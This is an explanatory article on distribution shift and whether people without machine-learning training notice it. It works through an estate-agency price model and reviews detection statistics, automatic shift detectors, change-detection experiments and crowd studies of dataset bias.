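# Do laypeople notice when a model's new cases differ from its training data?

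## What distribution shift is and what it takes to notice it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that extracts a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. Suppose an estate agency uses one to estimate house prices. Its developers fitted it to several thousand past sales, almost all of ordinary family houses, and its estimates for other family houses in the same towns are usually close to the sale price. The agency then takes on a number of large luxury houses. An agent enters their details and gets estimates in the same format as before, with no warning. Many of them are badly wrong. Nobody will learn the true prices until the houses sell, so until then the only check on the estimates is the agent, who has no training in machine learning but can see that these are large luxury houses.

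Researchers call the change in this story a distribution shift, which means that the cases people use a model on differ from the cases developers built it from. The old sales records are the training data, and the houses the agent enters later are the deployment data. A "distribution" is how often each kind of case occurs in a population. Another family house from the same towns is in-distribution for this model, and a mansion is out-of-distribution.

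### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write x for the inputs, which here means everything the program receives about a house, and y for the outcome, its price. The probability of each combination of house and price splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common houses of each description are. P(y|x) describes how likely each price is, given the description. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as any difference in P(x, y) between the training cases and the cases of use, so a change in either factor is enough. In covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays as it was. In concept shift P(y|x) changes, whether or not P(x) does. (A doctoral thesis, *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), also lists label shift, a change in how common each outcome is.)

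The move to luxury houses is a covariate shift if buyers value houses as they did before. A given mansion would have sold for the same price last year, but the records contain very few mansions. A concept shift would occur if mortgage rates jumped and the same family houses now sold for 15 per cent less. An agent who compared the new listings with the old ones would find no difference, because the houses' features, x, would not have changed. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without the true outcomes. Unlike a monitoring program, the agent may have read about the mortgage rates in the newspaper, but she could not detect the concept shift from the houses alone. An experiment on whether people can see that the cases have changed therefore tests whether they notice covariate shift, either alone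 or alongside a concept shift.

Covariate shift can cause errors even when the relation between houses and prices stays the same. The fitted model only approximates that relation, and fitting makes the approximation good where the training cases were plentiful. Suppose family houses sell for about $3,000 per square metre and houses above 400 square metres for about $5,000. A model fitted to family houses may amount to little more than "area times 3,000". For a house of 120 square metres, it predicts $360,000, which is about right. For one of 600 square metres, it predicts $1.8 million, but buyers pay $3 million.

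### From past accuracy to a new case

The agent does not see the fitted rule. If she gets any information about its quality, it is probably a single number, the stated accuracy. Developers compute it on test cases that they set aside from the same collection before fitting the model. Suppose the stated accuracy is 91 per cent, counting an estimate as correct if it falls within a tenth of the sale price. Applying this number to the next house involves reasoning roughly that the model was right on 91 per cent of a sample, and the next house comes from the population that supplied the sample, so the model has about a 91 per cent chance of being right about that house. The conclusion does not follow without the premise that the house comes from the same population.

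A change in the mix of houses can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model stays the same. Accuracy over a population is the average of a(x), the chance that the estimate is correct for a house of description x, weighted by P(x), the frequency of such houses. Suppose 98 per cent of the test houses are family houses, on which the model is right 92 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent are luxury houses, on which it is right 30 per cent of the time. The stated accuracy is 0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 91 per cent. If luxury houses come to make up 80 per cent of the agency's business, accuracy falls to 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.30, or about 42 per cent.

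Nor can the agent get from 91 to 42 by being careful. She would need the figure of 30 per cent for luxury houses, which the average conceals and which a test set of 1,000 houses would estimate from only 20 of them. After a concept shift she is worse off still, since a(x) itself has changed and even a separate figure for family houses would be out of date. (A shift can also raise accuracy, if the new cases happen to be easier.)

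Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, observe that the usual vocabulary hides this. Developers say that they test whether a model "generalises", but a test on held-out cases measures only how well it generalises to further cases from the same distribution. They quote the statistician David Hand, who thought the assumption that future cases match the training cases "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how far a stated accuracy sways laypeople. They note that a user can also draw on her own limited observation of the model's predictions and her knowledge of the domain. When the mansions first arrive, the agent has to rely on her knowledge of the domain.

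Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a user can believe a model's correct output without knowing that it is correct. On this view, a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge must be "safe", meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Suppose a model detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays but also labels SARS as Covid-19. Where SARS is almost absent, a doctor who believes the model can know that a patient has Covid-19. In a hospital with many SARS patients, a doctor who believes a correct diagnosis does not know it, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the output would have been the same. A reliabilist, who thinks a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, can answer that the only difference is that the model is less reliable in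 the second hospital, which seems adequate for this example. Vandenburgh's condition is stricter when a model stays accurate overall but uses an irrelevant feature, such as the empty space above a patient's shoulders. The condition requires a model to withstand only the shifts that are likely enough where it is used, and Vandenburgh leaves open how likely that is. On either view, whether the doctor's belief is justified or counts as knowledge depends on which other patients are in the hospital, and a single x-ray cannot show that.

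### Noticing, inferring and acting

To respond sensibly to a shift, a person has to notice that the new cases differ from the earlier ones, infer that the model will probably be less accurate on them, and rely on the model less. A person can easily take one of these steps without taking the next.

Consider first an agent who works from a spreadsheet at head office. The new properties are converted warehouses. Each has a floor area that is common among the old houses and a number of bedrooms that is common among them too, but the old records contain almost nothing with 250 square metres and one bedroom. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), another thesis, defines a shift in a single input separately from a shift in the inputs taken jointly, and a person who scans one column at a time will miss a change that lies in the combination.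 If a colleague mentioned the warehouses, this agent would at once expect trouble and set the estimates aside. She fails only at noticing. (One strange property would not settle the matter anyway, since it might be a rare member of the old population; how many it takes is a statistical question of its own.)

Another agent visits the mansions and is sure they are unlike anything the agency has sold. She would overrule a program she thought unreliable, but she assumes a computer that can price a small house can price a big one, so she accepts the estimates. She fails to infer from the difference in houses that the estimates may be less reliable. An example from Liu and colleagues suggests why this mistake might be natural. People recognise a chair in a painting as easily as in a photograph, but an image classifier trained on photographs loses accuracy on paintings. People who find the new cases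 easy have no reason from their own experience to expect the model to do worse on them.

A third agent sees the difference and expects large errors, but enters the program's figure anyway because the form is due at five o'clock. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system. Whether this is a mistake depends on the agent's alternative. If her own guess would be further off, using the program's figure is the better choice, even though she is right to distrust it.

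A person who starts relying less on a model has not necessarily noticed a distribution shift. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no information about a model's performance rely on it more when it agrees with them more often. A real estate agent might therefore find the program contradicting her more often, decide that it is no good, and stop following it without realizing that the houses now differ from those in the training data. A single absurd estimate could also make her stop following it.

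The opposite pattern is possible too. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, warns that people may rely more on an AI system when they find the task harder. An agent who notices the shift to mansions and finds them harder to judge may rely on the program more than before. Researchers have to ask her whether she noticed the shift, or give her a task that she can do only if she did.

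### How experiments measure reliance

Most of the relevant experiments measure how much participants rely on the model. Usually, a participant gives an answer, sees the model's answer, and may then revise their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found some version of this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

Yin and colleagues define the agreement fraction as the share of tasks on which the participant's final answer matches the model's. Their switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the model's answer. Suppose an estate agent judges whether each of 20 houses will sell above its asking price. She at first agrees with the model on 12 and disagrees on 8, then switches to the model's answer on 2 of the 8. If she keeps her other answers, her agreement fraction is 14/20, or 70 per cent, and her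 switch fraction is 2/8, or 25 per cent.

She then gets 20 mansions, on which the model makes many more errors. She agrees with it at first on only 4 and switches on 4 of the other 16. Agreement has dropped to 8/20, or 40 per cent, while the switch fraction is still 25 per cent. She switches as often as before when the model contradicts her, so the lower agreement comes entirely from her first answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement does not separate following the model from happening to think the same thing. The switch fraction does, but researchers can compute it only if people answer before seeing the model's answer. Definitions also vary. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which for the family houses could be read as 2/20, or 10 per cent.

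For numerical estimates the common measure is the size of the adjustment, or weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if she adopts its estimate. Suppose an agent first values the 600-square-metre house at $2.8 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.8 million, and settles on $2.6 million. She has moved $200,000 towards an estimate that was $1 million away, so the weight is 0.2. If the model's estimate had been $2.6 million, the same move would have given a weight of 1. Since a shift may well widen the gap between person and model, the weight of advice can fall even when people change their estimates by as many dollars as before.

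None of these numbers measures whether the person was right to follow the model. That requires the true answers, which can be used to count over-reliance, the cases in which she follows the model when it is wrong. Suppose she follows the model on 70 per cent of houses, regardless of whether it is right. If a shift raises the model's errors from 10 houses in 100 to 50, the number of errors she accepts rises from 7 to 35.

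The measures suit models that give one answer to one question, such as the small prediction models used in most of the experiments from 2019 to 2022. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the measures fit language models badly. A person may accept one paragraph of a chatbot's reply and reject the next, or absorb its framing over several turns without first recording their own answer.

### Who the laypeople are and what they see

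A layperson here is someone without training in machine learning, though they may have other expertise. A radiologist can be a layperson about models and still be far better than most people at seeing that a set of x-rays is unusual. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* therefore treats knowledge of AI as separate from knowledge of the domain, but study participants usually lack both. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 studies used lay users or crowd workers, with an average of about 309 participants per study. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. It found laypeople in at least 61.8 per cent of studies, most of them recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Experimenters often choose tasks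 to suit such participants. Yin and colleagues, for example, asked theirs to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, partly because this takes no special expertise.

Such participants typically learn very little about the training data. Participants in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) were told that the AI learned from "a large dataset" and is not perfect. Yin and colleagues told most of their participants the model's accuracy on a large data set of speed daters. Participants in *Who Should I Trust* (2023) took a tutorial on the meaning and range of each attribute, then saw two worked examples with the true answers. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) went further than most and made short videos about the model, including one on its training data. Information of this kind led people to follow both right and wrong recommendations more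 often.

A participant in a typical experiment thus has no training cases to compare a new case with. She can compare it only with the few cases she saw earlier in the session, or with whatever she imagines "a large dataset" to contain. If she fails to notice a shift, she may be poor at spotting differences, or she may not have known what the training data looked like.

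## How detectable a shift is, and how people detect change in the laboratory

An agent who knew exactly what the training data looked like could still miss a shift, because the old and new populations usually overlap. To judge whether she did badly, we have to compare her with the best anyone could have done with the same cases.

### The best possible observer

Suppose the floor areas in the old population of houses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 120 square metres and a standard deviation of 40. The new population has the same spread and a mean of 140, so the shift is half a standard deviation. An observer who knows this sees one house and has to say which population it comes from, when each is equally likely. Her best rule is to call the house new if it is larger than 130 square metres, which is halfway between the means. A house from the old population falls below 130 with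 probability Φ(0.25), or about 0.60, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. By symmetry, a house from the new population falls above 130 equally often, so the observer is right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she guessed at random.

More houses help, because an average varies less than a single house does. The average area of n independent houses has a standard deviation of 40/√n, while the gap between the two means stays at 20. Psychologists call the gap, measured in standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime"). Here

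d′ = 0.5√n and accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

With ten houses from the same population, d′ is 1.58 and the observer is right 79 per cent of the time. With thirty, d′ rises to 2.74 and she is right 91 per cent of the time. Nobody can do better from floor area alone, and a person who forgets some of the areas will do worse.

Shifts in several features at once are easier to detect. If k independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, d′ becomes 0.5√(kn), so one house with ten shifted features is as informative as ten houses with one each. Some shifts are obvious without calculation. For example, a 600-square-metre mansion is 12 standard deviations above the old mean.

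The figures of 60, 79 and 91 per cent apply when a shift is as likely as not, which is rarely true in an estate agency. Suppose ten new houses have an average area of 140. That average is about 3.5 times as probable under the new population as under the old one. If the agent had put the chance of a shift at 5 per cent beforehand, she should now put it at about 16 per cent. She could reasonably carry on as before, even if a shift had happened.

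They also assume that she knows both means. Someone who has to estimate them from samples needs many more cases. A standard two-sample test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs about 63 cases in each group to detect this shift with 80 per cent probability (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5²; the exact calculation gives 64). With ten cases in each group, it detects the shift less than one time in five. A study participant who has seen a few practice cases and then a few new ones is closer to this situation than to the ideal observer's.

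### Changes that no single feature shows

The converted warehouses in the earlier example were unusual only in how floor area and bedrooms combined. For a simplified version, suppose area and bedrooms are both normally distributed, with the same means and spreads in the old and new populations, but their correlation is 0.8 in the old population and −0.8 in the new one. An observer who looks only at area, or only at bedrooms, will be right half the time about which population the houses came from, even with 10,000 houses. The best rule using both is to call a house old if area and bedrooms are both above average or both below, and new otherwise. This rule is right 80 per cent of the time from a single house, so the change is easy to see for someone who knows which two columns to compare.

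After a pure concept shift, there is no such pair of columns, so d′ is zero for every n and the observer needs outcomes to detect the change. Suppose a rise in mortgage rates lifts the share of badly wrong estimates from 9 to 24 per cent. Once 20 houses have sold, the observer's best rule is to suspect a change if four or more estimates were badly wrong, and she will be right about 82 per cent of the time. But she may have to wait months for 20 sales.

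### What automatic detectors manage

Programs that compare new cases with stored old ones are a practical benchmark. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) altered images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They added noise, rotated and enlarged the images, or removed some of the images of zeros, among other changes, and recorded how often various detectors reported a shift.

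The best detector used the outputs of an image classifier, which gives each image a score for every possible label. For each label, the detector tested whether the scores for old and new images had the same distribution, using a stricter threshold because it ran many tests. The table shows the share of shifts it detected.

| New images | All shifts | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
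| 10 | 19% | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 50 | 47% | 14% | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Detection also depended on the share of new images that had changed. With 50 images, the detector caught 61 per cent of shifts that affected every image and 24 per cent of those that affected one image in ten. Another method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new. It did badly with 100 images or fewer because it has to learn the difference from those same images.

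A person who sees 50 cases and misses a small shift has therefore done no worse than a good statistical test usually would. The tests detect large shifts more often, so the standard for people is higher there. Even that standard may be too low, because the tests use no prior information about what digits normally look like, and someone who has read handwriting all her life needs only one image to notice heavy noise.

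### Visible shifts and harmful shifts

A shift can be detectable without making the model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of the circle around each object, then tested it on photographs taken from the other half. Their detectors correctly identified the shift, but the classifier was about as accurate as before. A person who noticed the change in viewing angle would have been wrong to expect more errors.

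They also found a shift where none was supposed to exist, between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference is highly statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but it is hard to see and does not harm the classifier's performance.

A shift can be harmful even when it is hard to see. CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of photographs intended to resemble the small photographs in CIFAR-10, with only subtle differences in how researchers assembled it. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 are less accurate on the later set. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested the older method of comparing outputs on 50 of these later photographs. It raised an alarm 12 per cent of the time, but they had set the detectors to give false alarms about 10 per cent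 of the time, so the method barely detected the shift.

Newer detectors look for signs of lost accuracy instead of any difference at all. Nguyen and colleagues based one, D3M, on the fact that many slightly different rules can fit the training data about equally well. These rules mostly agree on familiar cases but tend to disagree where the training data leave the answer open. D3M generates many variants of the model's last stage and finds the one that disagrees most often with the model on a batch of old cases. It repeats this for many batches to find the normal range. It raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement on a new batch is above nearly all the earlier ones.

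On CIFAR-10.1, D3M detected the shift 40 per cent of the time with 10 photographs and 74 per cent with 50. On microscope slides from hospitals with different staining and imaging, it detected the shift 89 per cent of the time with only 10 images, against 16 per cent for the older method. On heart disease records, it averaged 69 per cent with 50 patients, but results varied widely between runs. Detectron, the method introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, did about as well overall but, unlike D3M, needs the training data during use.

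D3M also correctly gave few alarms when a model trained on hospital ward patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy on patients from later years. It gave more alarms when the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages, which lowered its accuracy. An attentive doctor might well notice both changes in the patients, but only the second would give her reason to rely on the model less.

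*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's running error above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance, and limits how often the monitor may raise a false alarm. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same change in the data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. If recorded floor areas suddenly grow tenfold, the agency may have started handling much larger properties, or a colleague may have started entering areas in square feet. A monitoring program can detect the change in either case. An agent who visits the houses can tell at once which it is, but she may miss the fault if she never looks at the entries.

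The agent should not assume that the model will be less confident about cases unlike its training data. *Position*, a critique of detectors that rely on a classifier's own confidence or internal features, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains something that distinguishes cats from dogs. The agent could instead get true answers for the strangest cases, for example by having three of her oddest properties appraised by hand. Rabanser and colleagues got true labels for the images that their second classifier rated most unlike the old ones. This gave them a good idea of whether a shift was harmful, with far fewer labels than a full test would need.

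### How people respond to signs of change

Psychologists have studied change detection since the 1960s with tasks much simpler than pricing houses. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used urns of coloured balls. A computer started each round with an urn of mostly red balls, and before any draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants saw ten balls, one at a time, and after each gave the probability that the switch had happened.

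The right answer depends on the balls drawn and on two features of the system that produces them, the difference between the urns and the chance of a switch before each draw. The red urn held 60, 75 or 90 per cent red balls, and the blue urn held the same percentage of blue balls. The chance of a switch was 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent. If the first ball is blue, the chance of a switch is 2 per cent and the urns are 60:40, the odds that the urn has changed are (0.02/0.98) × 1.5, which is a probability of 3 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of a switch and 90:10 urns, the same ball gives odds of (0.20/0.80) × 9, which is a probability of 69 per cent.

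The 40 participants, recruited at the University of Chicago, had taken a median of three courses in mathematics or statistics. The screen showed them both facts throughout, and they earned more for more accurate probabilities. Still, they adjusted too little to the system. In the system with the most distinct urns and most frequent switches, a blue ball should have raised their estimate by a median of 23 percentage points, but they raised it by 12. In the system with the most similar urns and rarest switches, it should have raised their estimate by about 6 points, but they raised it by 2. Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal, here the balls, and too little to how informative it is or how common change is. This implies that people will under-react most when signals are clear and change is frequent, and over-react most when signals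 are noisy and change is rare.

These medians alone only weakly support that prediction. The shortfall in points was larger in the first system, but the two responses were fairly close as a share of the required rise (about 50 and 39 per cent), and participants under-reacted on average in 11 of the 12 systems. A statistical model fitted to all the judgements gives better evidence. It estimates how heavily people weighted the chance of a switch and the difference between urns in each system, and all nine comparisons between those weights were in the predicted direction.

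In another of their experiments, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball for 9 cents per correct answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for an ideal predictor, and changed their prediction 42 per cent more often than the ideal predictor did. They first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 90 per cent in the most changeable system with the clearest signals, but only 11 per cent in the most stable and noisy system. Some of those early bets may have been attempts to match the mix of colours, since a red urn with 40 per cent blue balls often produces blue ones.

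The results of a third experiment, with 32 undergraduates, are harder to explain as noise in people's answers. Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls so that the correct final probability of a change was nearly the same in different systems. For example, it was 41 per cent both for three reds followed by three blues in a stable, noisy system and for red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a changeable system with clearer signals. Random error around the right answer would have produced the same average estimate for both. Participants instead gave higher estimates when the sequence of balls suggested a change and lower ones when only the system made a change likely, and 29 of the 32 individually showed this tendency.

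Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern when they ran the task with 30 people in a brain scanner. On average, participants treated a 1 per cent chance of a switch as if it were 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as if it were 6.5 per cent, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. They treated a ball that should have multiplied the odds by 9 as if it multiplied them by about 3.5, and one that should have multiplied them by 1.5 as if it did so by about 2. People who were more sensitive to the chance of a switch were not reliably more sensitive to how informative the balls were.

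Massey and Wu trace system neglect to a broader habit of judging evidence by how striking it is and giving too little weight to how much of it there is. If a coin favours either heads or tails, 70 to 30, then 32 heads in 60 tosses are stronger evidence that it favours heads than four in five, though four in five looks more convincing. The odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is four in the longer run and three in the shorter one, so the odds in favour of heads are about 30 to 1 after the longer run and 13 to 1 after the shorter. An agent with the same habit might abandon a sound program after four odd houses out of five, and then keep using a failing one through a long, slight drift towards larger houses.

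### Whether people know that change is possible

Massey and Wu told their participants to expect a possible switch, but related research has tested people without that information. In 2014 Gallistel and colleagues had people watch rings drawn from a box and use a slider to show their current estimate of the proportion of one colour. The proportion sometimes changed without warning, and participants could press a button marked "I think the box has changed", and another to take it back. Participants tracked the proportion closely, typically leaving the slider alone for many draws and then moving it in a jump.

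In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) at first failed to reproduce this accuracy with a slowly oscillating proportion. In their first experiment, 30 people each saw 2,000 rings. Their estimates of the proportion were off by 33 percentage points on average when each cycle lasted 200 draws, and by 25 points when it lasted 500. A 2017 experiment with four people and the 200-draw cycle had found an average error of 16 points. Forsgren and colleagues then reread the earlier studies and realised that the participants in them had been warned that the proportion could change.

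They then ran a second experiment with 60 people, gave half of them the warning, and varied how much effort it took to move the slider. When moving it was laborious, as in the earlier studies, the warning cut the average error from 31 points to 16. When moving it was easy, the warning made much less difference (28 points against 26). The researchers suggest that when changing an answer is a nuisance and nobody has mentioned change, people may infer that the experimenter does not expect many changes. On this evidence, a warning can help a lot but does not always do so. Afterwards, about 35 of the 60 could draw a graph showing that the proportion had gone back and forth, though they had trouble showing how far and how often.

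### How people judge similarity

Balls and rings differ only in colour. With houses, a person has to decide which differences count, and theories of similarity describe how she might do it. Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 that people compare two things by their features. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b,

similarity of a to b = θf(A and B) − αf(A but not B) − βf(B but not A)

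Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, θ is the weight people give to the features a and b share, α the weight they give to those only a has, and β the weight they give to those only b has. Suppose a converted warehouse shares four features with a typical family house, has five others of its own, and lacks one that the family house has, and each feature has a prominence of 1. People usually give more weight to the distinctive features of a, the thing they are asked about, so let α be 0.8, β be 0.2 and θ be 1. The similarity of the warehouse to the family house is 4 − 4 − 0.2, or −0.2. The similarity of the family house to the warehouse is 4 − 0.8 − 1, or 2.2. Asking how similar the new houses are to the old ones can therefore get a different answer from asking how similar the old ones are to the new.

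Whether people notice a difference also depends on what else they see. When Tversky asked people which country was most like Austria, they chose Sweden most often from a list of Sweden, Poland and Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, they chose Hungary most often. The first list draws attention to Cold War politics, and the second to geography. Similarly, a warehouse listed among family houses may stand out because it has no bedrooms, but among office blocks people may mistake it for a home.

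Exemplar models add an account of memory. They assume that people store individual cases and judge a new one by its similarity to all of them. In a common version, the similarity of two cases x and y is

exp(−c Σ wₖ|xₖ − yₖ|)

where xₖ and yₖ are their values on feature k, wₖ is the share of attention that feature k receives, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Take a large house that differs from a remembered one by three units in floor area and half a unit in its number of bedrooms, and set c to 1. If nine tenths of a person's attention goes to bedrooms, the similarity is 0.47. If nine tenths goes to floor area, it is 0.06. Two people can look at the same house, remember the same earlier house, and reasonably disagree about whether anything has changed. Any experiment that asks people to rate the similarity of a model's new cases will pick up this difference in attention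 along with their ability to see the shift.

People have some trouble deciding which features to attend to. In a review of how humans and machines generalise, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) report that people tend to begin with a simple rule about one or two features and rely more on remembered examples as they see those examples again. They attend mainly to the features they expect to be relevant, and when different features become relevant, they find it hard to stop using the old ones. An estate agent who has learned to judge houses by location and size may be slow to notice that the new houses all have a different heating system.

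People can look carefully at a house or a photograph and still miss the features a model uses. Thalmann and Schulz note that an image classifier may recognise cows by the green background they usually stand against. A person would still easily recognise a cow on a beach, and might rate the picture as quite similar to the earlier ones, but the green background the classifier used is gone. Noise too faint for people to see, however carefully they look, can also mislead such classifiers.

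### What the laboratory tasks leave out

Like the agent, participants in the urn experiments saw ambiguous cases one at a time and weren't told when the change came. But they knew what both populations looked like and how often to expect a switch, they had only one feature to watch, and the experimenter asked them about a change after every ball. The agent has none of these aids, and she is trying to price houses at the same time. If people who have taken statistics courses misjudge whether an urn has changed, even with its contents on the screen, users of a model will probably do no better with a subtle shift in a long list of features.

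The urn experiments are much weaker evidence about conspicuous shifts. A ball can't differ from the others as much as a mansion differs from a terraced house, and people know a good deal about houses before an experiment begins. The agent also has more to work out than the urn participants, who only had to judge whether the source of the balls had changed. She still has to decide whether the change makes the program less accurate, and then update her belief about its accuracy, which she may do slowly.

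A study participant may also not remember the right cases for comparison. If the first twenty houses she saw were already unlike the training data, the twenty-first could seem familiar to her.

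## Experiments that ask people whether the cases have changed

Massey and Wu asked their participants after every draw whether the urn had changed. Researchers who study machine-learning models have seldom asked users directly whether the cases have changed. They usually change the cases and record the decisions people make with the model's help, as Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) did in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*.

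Chiang and Yin examined reliance under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call it surprising that Chiang and Yin's participants relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. Their summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and it covers only reliance, not whether participants thought the new cases looked different.

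The participants need not have missed the shift, since people who notice one may rely on a model more if they find the new cases harder too. Doing so can even be sensible. Suppose an agent's own estimates for family houses are typically off by $60,000 and the program's by $30,000, with no bias in either and no connection between the errors. She gets the most accurate mix of the two if she gives the program's estimate a weight of

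(her error)² / ((her error)² + (program's error)²)

which is 3,600/4,500, or 0.80. With mansions, her errors grow to $600,000 and the program's to $200,000. The best weight is now 0.90. The program has become much worse, and she should still rely on it more, because she has become worse by a larger factor.

### Naming what has changed

In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people, recruited through university mailing lists, what differed between two collections of celebrity photographs. Most participants had taken some computer science, but 49 of the 60 had never taken a class in artificial intelligence.

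The old collection held 5,000 photographs. The new one held 9,000 more of the same kind and 1,000 that contained a change. In one task the changes were glasses, smiles and neckties, and in the other they were hats and facial hair. Because 15,000 photographs are too many to compare by eye, a program gave each one a "suspicion score" for how unlikely it was to come from the old collection. In preliminary tests on 80 artificial changes, the score ranked a changed photograph above an unchanged one about 80 per cent of the time.

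Participants then looked at old and new photographs side by side. In some versions of the interface, they picked a suspicious photograph and saw the most similar ones from each collection. In the others, they picked from groups that the program had already formed. The researchers also varied how the program measured similarity, which made four versions in all. Participants spent 10 to 20 minutes on each task and listed up to five changes. The totals below are summed across the four versions.

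| Change | Participants who named it, of 60 | Range across versions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hats | 58 (97%) | 14 to 15 |
| Smiles | 33 (55%) | 6 to 13 |
| Glasses | 26 (43%) | 4 to 11 |
| Facial hair | 15 (25%) | 1 to 6 |
| Neckties | 9 (15%) | 1 to 4 |

Nearly everyone found the hats and very few found the neckties, although all the participants were looking for changes and had the same amount of time. The layout mattered too. Eleven of 15 people found the glasses in the only version that put faces with sunglasses together in a single display. A low score in a study like this may reflect a poor display as much as participants' poor ability to notice changes.

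Participants also named many changes that the researchers had not made. In the first task they named an average of 1.1 real changes and 1.3 false ones, and in the second about 1.2 of each. The best version of the first task did much better, with 1.6 real changes and 0.5 false ones. (Some of the false ones may have been real side effects. Photographs chosen because they contain neckties probably also contain more men and more suits.)

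Everyone in this study knew that something had changed. Olson and colleagues did not test the case where nothing had changed, which they left for later work, so their results measure how well people identify a change, not whether they would notice one. The estate agent has a much harder task than their participants, because nobody has told her to look for a change and she can't see the old houses side by side with the new ones.

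### Comparing a data set with the world

People who have never seen a model's training data can still compare new cases with what they know of the world. In *Crowdsourcing Detection of Sampling Biases in Image Datasets*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers apply this knowledge to a data set instead, showing them its images and asking how it differed from the real world. Sampling bias becomes a distribution shift if, for example, developers train a model on a data set in which every aeroplane is in the sky and people then use it on photographs taken at airports.

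Kalananthan, Kichutkin and colleagues (2024) built *MindSet*, a web version of the workflow. Each worker first sees a sample of images and writes a question and answer about something the images share, such as "Where are the aeroplanes?" and "In the sky". The instructions encourage questions that start with what, where, when or how, and discourage ones about features that such objects normally have. The researchers merge questions that mean the same thing.

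Workers then see a fresh sample of images and answer each of these questions only if at least half of the images share the same answer. Finally, the researchers turn each question and answer into a general statement, such as "aeroplanes are in the sky", and workers judge whether it is true of the real world or only of the data set.

The rule about half the images limits what the workflow can find. Suppose a worker sees 15 images, as in *MindSet*'s example screen. If 70 per cent of the data set has some property, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least eight of the 15 will show it. The chance falls to 21 per cent if 40 per cent of the data set has the property, and to almost zero if 10 per cent does. So workers would almost never report a property as rare as the changes in Olson and colleagues' photographs, unless a program first picked out the suspicious images.

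Hu and colleagues report that crowds using the workflow detected sampling biases in data sets with planted biases and in real ones that computer-vision researchers widely use. Kalananthan and colleagues call these results encouraging but the study small. The final judgement depends on what workers believe about the world. If most of them think that nearly all nurses are women, they may accept a data set without male nurses as realistic, and asking more people with the same belief will not help. Kalananthan and colleagues therefore stress that the crowd must be diverse. They also warn that paying people for each entry could produce entries that do not fit the images, and so more false reports.

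### Judging a model by its mistakes

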